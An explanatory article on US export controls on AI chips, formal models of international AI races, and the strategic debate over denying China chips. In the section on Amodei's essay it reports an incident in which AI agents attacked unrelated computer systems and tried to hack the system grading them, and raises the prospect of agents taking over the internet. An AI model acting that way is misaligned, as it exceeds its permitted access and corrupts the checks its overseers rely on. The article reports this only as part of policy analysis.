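# International AI Restrictions and the Risk of a Race Between Nations

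## What is restricted, by whom, and what a race would mean

International AI restrictions are government limits, applied across borders, on who may obtain or build advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are US export controls on AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to keep the most powerful of these chips from China, revising its rules every year.

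Controls of this kind are a form of denial, in which one state keeps a technology from another without its consent, as when Washington bars the sale of a chip to Chinese buyers. Mutual restraint means that rival states accept limits together on what each may build or do. An example would be a promise by both Washington and Beijing not to train models above a certain size. One government can impose denial alone, but the target has a strong incentive to get round it. Mutual restraint needs at least two willing governments, and each has to trust the other or be able to check on it.

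People disagree about whether such restrictions make AI development safer or push the two countries into a more dangerous competition. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what the rules cover and how they work.

### Why chips are the point of control

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's output is good. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip does many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The chip draws the numbers from stacks of fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory. Developers of the largest models link tens or hundreds of thousands of chips together to train them, and need chips again to run the models for users. The processing power available for training and running models is called compute.

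Building a model also takes data, methods and skilled people, all of which governments find hard to stop at a border. Laboratories around the world can read a published method the day it appears. Chips are easier to control because nobody can download them, customs officers can count them, and their makers know who ordered them.

The supply of AI chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the AI chips in the world's data centres. AMD, Google and a few others design most of the rest, and Huawei leads among Chinese designers with its Ascend series. Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, while three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) supply nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to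 print the finest circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. Few firms try to make leading chips, because a factory costs $20 billion or more and earns that back only if its engineers keep the share of faulty chips low across many hundreds of production steps. The firms that succeed are mostly in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security, which is why Washington could try to deny access to this technology. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of their own chip-making machines since 2023.

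Chip controls are hard to limit to military uses because the same chips serve many purposes. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, lists communications products, medical devices and weapons alongside AI among the uses of advanced semiconductors. The US government gives military reasons for its controls, and the stated aim of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is to keep China from technologies that would modernise its armed forces. But a rule that stops a country's army from buying a chip usually stops its online retailers too.

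### How an export control works

Most export controls require the seller to get permission rather than banning a sale outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive goods, and anyone who wants to ship a listed good to certain destinations must apply to it for a licence. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", which means officials weigh each application. Switching between these policies can open or close a trade even if the list of goods stays the same.

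Export controls depend on the recipient as well as the destination. BIS maintains the Entity List, a register of foreign firms and institutions that may receive controlled goods only under licence. According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. The committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a firm on the list even if all the others want it removed.

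Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on the buyer's nationality. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) states that this applies even if the buyer is located elsewhere. Without this rule, a Chinese firm could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and order its chips there.

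The foreign direct product rule makes the system effective outside the United States. Under it, BIS claims authority over foreign-made goods produced with certain US technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories use American tools, and chip designers everywhere use American design software, so a chip that has never entered the United States can still need a US licence. In 2020, after BIS applied such a rule to Huawei, TSMC stopped taking orders from the company. A foreign firm that ignores the rule risks fines and being placed on the Entity List itself, which would cut a chip factory off from American machines and spare parts.

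These rules covered only the movement of goods. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent time on them from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS left this practice, known as remote access, unrestricted for four years after the first chip rules.

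### The main US rules since 2022

- 7 October 2022. BIS issued what BIS itself later called the first of a series of rules. It required a licence to send China chips above set performance limits, together with much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data with one another more slowly and so fell under the limits.
- October 2023 (in force from 17 November). BIS redrew the limits to catch those versions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary, also lists a duty to notify BIS of sales of some chips just below the limits, an exemption for consumer products, and the worldwide licence requirement for buyers with headquarters in embargoed countries.
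- 2 December 2024. BIS brought high-bandwidth memory under control and added two foreign direct product rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* puts the aims bluntly: to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry.
- January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted the whole world into tiers for chip licences, and it placed the first US export control on the weights (the trained numbers) of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.
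- April to August 2025. The government changed course twice on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. In April it told Nvidia that sales to China needed a licence, which halted them. In July it promised the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue.
- 15 January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the much stronger H200, and chips like it, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau.
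- 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to rented compute, added five countries to the licence regime and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

The H200 decision came with conditions. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, an independent laboratory in the United States must first test samples from each batch, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

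US export controls have changed too often to be treated as one policy with one effect. Within nine months, the US government blocked sales of the H20 to China, allowed them for a fee, and then offered China a chip with more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed, which President Trump announced in December 2025. It tightened the controls again in November 2026. The long-run direction is towards more control, but a Chinese firm planning a data centre in 2025 faced a different policy every few months, and that uncertainty is itself a reason to want a domestic supplier.

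### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule followed a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported that Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement from an agency of the Commerce Department. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that renamed the field for official purposes.

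Under its central provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS reviews applications case by case.

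"Significant" has a number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, so

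TPP of one H200 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That threshold is low. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same arithmetic speed, and the largest data centres of 2026 hold hundreds of thousands. A Chinese firm can still rent enough chips to run experiments or a modest service without anyone needing a licence, but far fewer than a leading model requires.

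BIS anticipated some obvious workarounds. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several small sites, because it applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to work as a unified whole. If chips are imported for a local bank and rented to a Chinese laboratory a year later, the change of use needs its own licence, whoever holds the chips by then. The usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legality of those older arrangements contestable, which is unsurprising given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

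The data-centre licence does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users. This is a large exemption. A Chinese video app may go on renting thousands of chips in Thailand to recommend clips, but the operator needs a licence if the chips are used to train a language model.

Under a separate provision, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption lifts only the country licence, not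 the separate control on serving Chinese customers. BIS also threatened governments that "tolerate evasion" with possible import restrictions and a worse standing in the US export control system, although Washington otherwise counts these countries as partners.

The last set of provisions deals with chips that a Chinese firm might design itself and have somebody else make. Factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's, called foundries, build chips to their customers' designs. In January 2025, with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency began to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, sets out the mechanics for readers of the Korean newspaper ETNews. The presumption covers logic chips from the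 16- and 14-nanometre generations of manufacturing onward, and there were three ways to rebut it:

- the designer has US approval or authorisation;
- the foundry itself verifies that the chip is not a restricted one;
- one of 24 approved packaging firms verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion (Nvidia's H100, for comparison, has 80 billion).

A designer that is based in China, Russia or another listed country, or has its ultimate parent there, can now use only the approval or authorisation routes. The same applies to designers in the five added countries. According to 이, BIS feared that Chinese owners would set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split an AI chip into pieces small enough to pass the transistor test, and order the pieces from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Small design firms were the main users of the closed routes, and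 even a firm in Singapore with no Chinese connection loses access to them.

Because the rule is "interim final", it took effect on publication, but the public may comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may still change it.

### What a race would mean

People use "race" loosely for any competition in AI. A narrower and more useful definition is a competition in which each state speeds up, or takes more risk, because it fears that the other will reach the goal first. Taking more risk could mean releasing a model after two weeks of safety testing instead of three months, or connecting it to weapons before anyone understands how it fails. The goal varies with the speaker. It may be the best commercial models, a decisive military advantage, or AI that can build the next generation of AI with little human help. This last goal, known as recursive self-improvement, could make an early lead grow by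 itself.

Two states can end up in a race that neither wants. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic analysis in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Suppose a government buys a large cluster of AI chips to find the flaws in its own power grid's software before hackers do. Its neighbour sees that the cluster could find flaws in the neighbour's grid just as well, and buys a bigger one. Neither planned an attack, but both have spent a great deal and are more afraid. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether an onlooker can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Where attack has the advantage and the two look alike, even states that want only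 to be left alone have reason to arm. With AI chips, the two are hard to tell apart, since a data centre looks the same from outside whatever runs in it.

Critics of denial think that it feeds this process and provokes a race. They argue that a state that loses access to chips concludes that its rival means to hold it back, spends heavily on making its own, and grows less willing to discuss safety with the government that cut it off. Defenders answer that restrictions slow the race or make it safer, because a state with fewer chips builds powerful AI later, however determined it is, and a front-runner with a comfortable lead can slow down and test its systems. Both sides could be partly right, since denial could delay China by some years and also harden its determination to catch up. The argument would then be about which effect is larger and which lasts longer.

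A limit that both sides keep would remove the fear that drives a race, but if neither side can tell whether the other is complying, that fear will remain even after they sign an agreement.

Either claim is hard to establish because the definition of a race requires showing cause. China set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014 and published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in 2017, years before the October 2022 controls. Growth in Chinese chip spending since the controls is therefore weak evidence that they provoked it, unless one can show China would have spent less without them.

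## Mathematical models of a technology race

Nobody can observe what China would have done over the past four years without the chip controls, so researchers use mathematical models instead. They assume what each side wants and can do, work out how both would behave, and then change one quantity at a time, such as the size of the lead, to see its effect. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, but the models show which facts the dispute over restrictions depends on.

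### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that many later papers build on. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster. The losers build nothing, so their precautions don't affect this risk.

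A team values its own success at 1, a disaster, which affects everyone, at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without letting the rival overtake it. Four steps give that level of safety.

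1. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap in capability by taking fewer precautions.
2. A rival that wins by the smallest possible margin succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ. Its expected payoff is therefore s − Δ.
3. If the rival stays behind instead, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the rival.
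4. The rival overtakes when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain safety of at most Δ/e (or complete safety, if the lead is at least as large as the enmity), and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as the extreme case of a more general model and add that the laggard's safety is (1 − e)Δ/e. This equals Δ/e − Δ, which agrees with the first step.

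With numbers put in, the formula gives both sides of the dispute something to point to:

| Case | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Safety Δ/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Controls widen the lead, enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Controls widen the lead and raise enmity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| An agreement halves enmity at the old lead | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |

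Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters here. Controls that widen the lead by half make the race safer if they raise enmity by less than half, which in this example means keeping it below 0.75. Much therefore depends on where enmity starts. It cannot exceed 1 in the model, so if it already stands at 0.9 it can rise by only a ninth, and almost any gain in the lead is worth having. If it starts at 0.3, one bad quarrel could double it. Someone who thinks that relations between Washington and Beijing can hardly get worse has a reason to favour denial, and someone who thinks there is still a good deal of goodwill to lose has a reason to oppose it. (The ceiling of 1 is a convenience. Armstrong and colleagues set aside teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to the other's triumph.)

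The model leaves out several things that matter for chip controls. The lead is fixed, so a rival that loses access to foreign chips cannot build its own and close the gap later. The leader also uses its whole lead for safety, because speed has no use in the model except to win. The defenders' case for denying chips to rivals depends on this assumption more than on any other. A real front-runner could use a comfortable lead to develop new products or get further ahead, and then the controls would not have improved safety.

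### A rival that is behind but still capable

In the 2013 model, a bigger lead always makes the race safer. That result depends on the laggard having no real chance of winning once the leader has chosen its safety level. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the laggard a chance and reaches a different result.

In the model, two states learn about a dangerous technology at a random pace. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying may win the race, cause a shared disaster or achieve nothing. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then use it without risk, but its rival may get there first.

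In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of losing anyway. Winning instead of losing is worth e, the level of enmity, and a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e. When enmity is 0.3, the expected gain from deploying is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the laggard waits. When enmity is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.05, so it deploys.

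Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard holds back and the race becomes more dangerous only if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is reasonably capable, the race is more dangerous when the laggard is behind than when the two are level, because a state that has drawn level can reach the same performance with technology it understands better. They compare this to the end of a running race, where runners far behind give up and runners who are level run fairly, but a runner slightly behind may cut a corner.

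Chip controls that leave China slightly behind and much angrier could produce this kind of laggard, whereas controls strict enough to take it out of contention would not. In the simplified example, with enmity at 0.9, controls would have to push the laggard's chance of winning below about 1% to stop it from gambling. Moderate controls look worse in this model than in the previous one. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk.

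They also found that sharing safety research, a popular form of cooperation, can make a disaster more likely. Making a technology somewhat safer can lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited, an effect known as risk compensation. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance that it causes a disaster is below about 17%, and neither does if the chance is above about 20%. A safety advance that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. The effect weakens as enmity grows, because bitter rivals deploy the dangerous version anyway, so any safety improvement helps.

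### Knowing how far the rival has got

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two rivals are in more danger when each can see the other's progress. For two teams with enmity 1, each with a capability anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

This is because the two kinds of knowledge lead different teams to cut corners on safety. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When both capabilities are public, a team cuts corners whenever the other is close, even if both are strong enough that they would otherwise have been careful. At lower levels of enmity, the order of the last two cases can reverse.

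Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how surely a small advantage in performance brings victory. They give state 1 a probability of winning of

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where k is each state's capability minus its safety and m measures decisiveness. With an advantage of 0.2, state 1 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. The 2013 model is the limit in which m is infinite and the better performer always wins. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little and both states stay fairly careful.

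In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6, and less dangerous when m is below 6. Secrecy does harm because a state may wrongly believe it is far behind. The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders boasted about their intercontinental missiles and the US Air Force believed them. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case and three others to fit the four combinations of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

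They also drop the assumption that only the winner can do damage. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, each state has less reason to be careful, since it alone bears the burden of its precautions while the other shares the benefit, and overall risk rises. This matters for denial because a Chinese laboratory that controls have pushed into second place would keep running experiments.

All these results assume that each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to cheating. Information has a different effect when the sides can observe each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a steady, independent pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms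 race. If it is high, the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) is restraint, in which the leader pauses until safety knowledge catches up. In a middle range, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and the firms' expectations of each other can determine which one occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. They wrote about firms, but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

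The two findings are consistent. Showing two hostile states that they are close to level may frighten both into cutting corners, but if they have already agreed to hold back, each needs to see that the other is doing so. Inspections would provide evidence of that restraint. Denying access to chips may make both progress and restraint harder to observe, since a company that obtains diverted chips has a strong reason to conceal how much compute it has.

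### Putting chip controls into a model

Few formal models represent controls directly. The most detailed attempt is *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. It models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, which depends on its compute, and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower draws near. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

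Gan takes the estimate of the danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development by the leader has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance is 80% if both countries race, and 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and spends that time on safety research.

The model treats hardware controls as a handicap on the follower's research. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting its research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Either change lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 28% if the leader still pauses for 12 months, and to 24% if the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how the leader uses its lead, as in the 2013 model. Halving diffusion, for instance by better protecting algorithms against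 theft, lengthens the catch-up time further, to 14.9 months, and lowers the risk to 18% if the leader uses the extra time to extend its pause.

Chips matter so little in Gan's model because diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan derived that share from the assumed six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring it. If Chinese laboratories owe more of their progress to their own compute, chip controls would have a larger effect. The model also assumes that the follower doesn't respond to the controls, for example by building chip factories, and it leaves out enmity. Gan's figures therefore estimate what denial might gain without counting its main alleged harm.

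### When would rivals agree to slow down?

Researchers have modelled agreements more than controls. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two identical countries, exactly one of which will build artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work). Each country either proceeds at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting precautions. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk of haste, both tend to accelerate, even where both would be better off if they slowed down together. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

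The first of these situations is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, where each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Reassurance may be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma even a government that fully trusts its rival will race unless an agreement penalizes cheating.

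Which of the two applies depends on the numbers, as a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, makes clear. Each state either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version, where the winner takes all, losing is worth 0. Catastrophe costs C, which can be much larger than 1. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these ranges:

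- below C ≈ 1.6, each state races whatever the other does;
- between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise;
- above about 8.9, each pauses regardless.

The middle range is the trust dilemma. A state that leads by 0.2 on the model's scale of capability is willing to join a mutual pause however small C is, but the laggard will join only if C is at least 3.6, because it would win 12% of the time if both paused and 38% if it raced alone. Denial could therefore make the weaker state less willing to accept mutual restraint by widening the gap.

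This model connects to the first one through the scale that Armstrong and colleagues used, on which a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Losing a winner-takes-all race is worth C/(1 + C) on that scale, so enmity is 1/(1 + C). If both governments think that losing control of AI would be three times as bad as a safe win is good, their enmity is 0.25, as low as in the agreement case of the table above, even if neither likes the other any better. Convincing governments that the danger is real therefore has the same effect in these models as improving relations between them.

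A country's incentive to cheat on an agreement depends on how quickly the other side would detect it. The model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and makes the cheater's chance of winning the race depend on the speed of detection. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster for everyone. If detection is fast, the first to cheat has only a 50% chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, less than keeping the agreement. If detection is so slow that the cheater has a 90% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44, more than keeping the agreement.

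Gan extends this reasoning over time. In the main example a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race, which is also what it gets if inspectors catch it in time. Let q be the chance that they do. Cheating does not pay if

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 32%. That sounds easy enough. But chips go on accumulating during a pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to overtake at the start of the pause and only 5.7 after two years. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement can begin.

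The compute gap affects this timetable in two opposite ways. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too little time for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring. Controls that maintain the gap would therefore give inspectors more time and could, in that respect, support mutual restraint. But if the leader can also expect 55% of the control over AI after an open race, instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement and the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.8.

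In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but if the prize for being first is large, it holds only when the gap between the two is within certain limits. Rivals might also restrain each other by threatening sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a system without modelling it formally. The system would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could disrupt them. In all the formal models described here, a laggard can respond to falling behind only by speeding up, so they leave out one of the more frightening responses, an attack on a rival's data centres.

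### Directions and magnitudes

In all of these models that include enmity between the states, more of it never makes the race safer, whether the states choose once or over many periods, and whether or not they can see each other's progress. The effect of a wider lead depends on whether the laggard still has a realistic chance of winning, and the effect of better information depends on whether the two sides are racing or trying to keep an agreement. To use these models to judge its own controls, a government would need to know how much the controls widen the lead and raise enmity, how much of the lead its own developers would use to improve safety, and how capable the controls leave the rival.

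No model supplies those values. Researchers can try to estimate the lead in months, but nobody knows how much safety a lead of a given length provides. Enmity is harder to estimate, because researchers would have to find out how Chinese leaders rank an American victory against a disaster that hits everyone, and how American leaders rank a Chinese victory against the same disaster. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control in the agreement game. The results can be very sensitive to such choices. When Gan replaces the game's illustrative risks with those of the catastrophe scenario, an agreement is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4 of the pause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, it stops being workable almost as soon as it begins.

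## The strategic arguments for and against denying a rival AI chips

Governments have to decide on chip controls without the values that the models require as inputs, so they rely on strategic arguments, which start from claims about what a rival wants and how valuable a lead in AI is. The main argument for denying a rival chips is that it gives more time to make AI safe. Opponents answer that the rival will learn to manage without American chips, or that denial is part of a race that would ruin even the winner. Others expect states to use sabotage to stop each other's most dangerous projects, regardless of who has more chips.

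Most people in this debate have a stake in it. Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of denial, runs Anthropic, an American company that competes with Chinese AI developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, plans to go public, and would benefit from each of Amodei's proposals. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which would sell more chips under looser controls. Chinese ministries represent the country that the controls target, while American officials represent the country that is ahead. Among the people behind the sabotage theory, Eric Schmidt invests in AI and military technology, Alexandr Wang built a company that worked for AI developers and the Pentagon, and Dan Hendrycks, like many safety researchers, depends on donors who already consider AI dangerous.

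### Denial as a way to buy time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He gives two reasons. Since about the summer of 2026, progress has sped up sharply because AI does more of the work of building the next generation of AI. And in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks that an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger, and proposes three steps:

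1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

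Amodei writes that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" American companies hold over authoritarian rivals. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes this passage in order to attack it. In his view, a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead, so Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling, remote access and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the answers of someone else's model). In January, when the US government was opening the way for sales of H200 chips to China, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quoted him comparing such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

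The argument has this form:

1. AI developers need more time to make their systems safe.
2. American developers can take that time only while they stay ahead of Chinese developers, who would be less careful.
3. Withholding chips slows Chinese developers down.
4. Therefore, withholding chips gives American developers more time to make their systems safe.

Suppose American companies could build a dangerous system in 12 months and Chinese companies could build it in 18. The American companies could spend six months on safety and still finish at the same time as the Chinese companies. If chip controls slowed Chinese work by a third, the Chinese companies would need 27 months, and the American lead would grow to 15 months. The American companies could then spend nine months on safety and still finish six months ahead. Amodei says the United States can pace its development without losing its lead.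 This works only if chip controls add months to the lead at least as fast as the slowdown uses them up.

The third premise is partly supported. Tarun Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chip-making tools is the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. That leaves open how much a chip shortage slows a developer. In Gan's model, most of a follower's progress came from the leader's methods. If that is right, the requests about distillation and security at the companies matter at least as much as the ban on chip sales.

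Shultz disputes the second premise, saying Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. The incidents that alarmed Amodei happened at American companies, which weakens the contrast between the two countries. But a weaker version of Amodei's argument still holds, because a second developer in a hurry adds to the danger even if it is as careful as the first.

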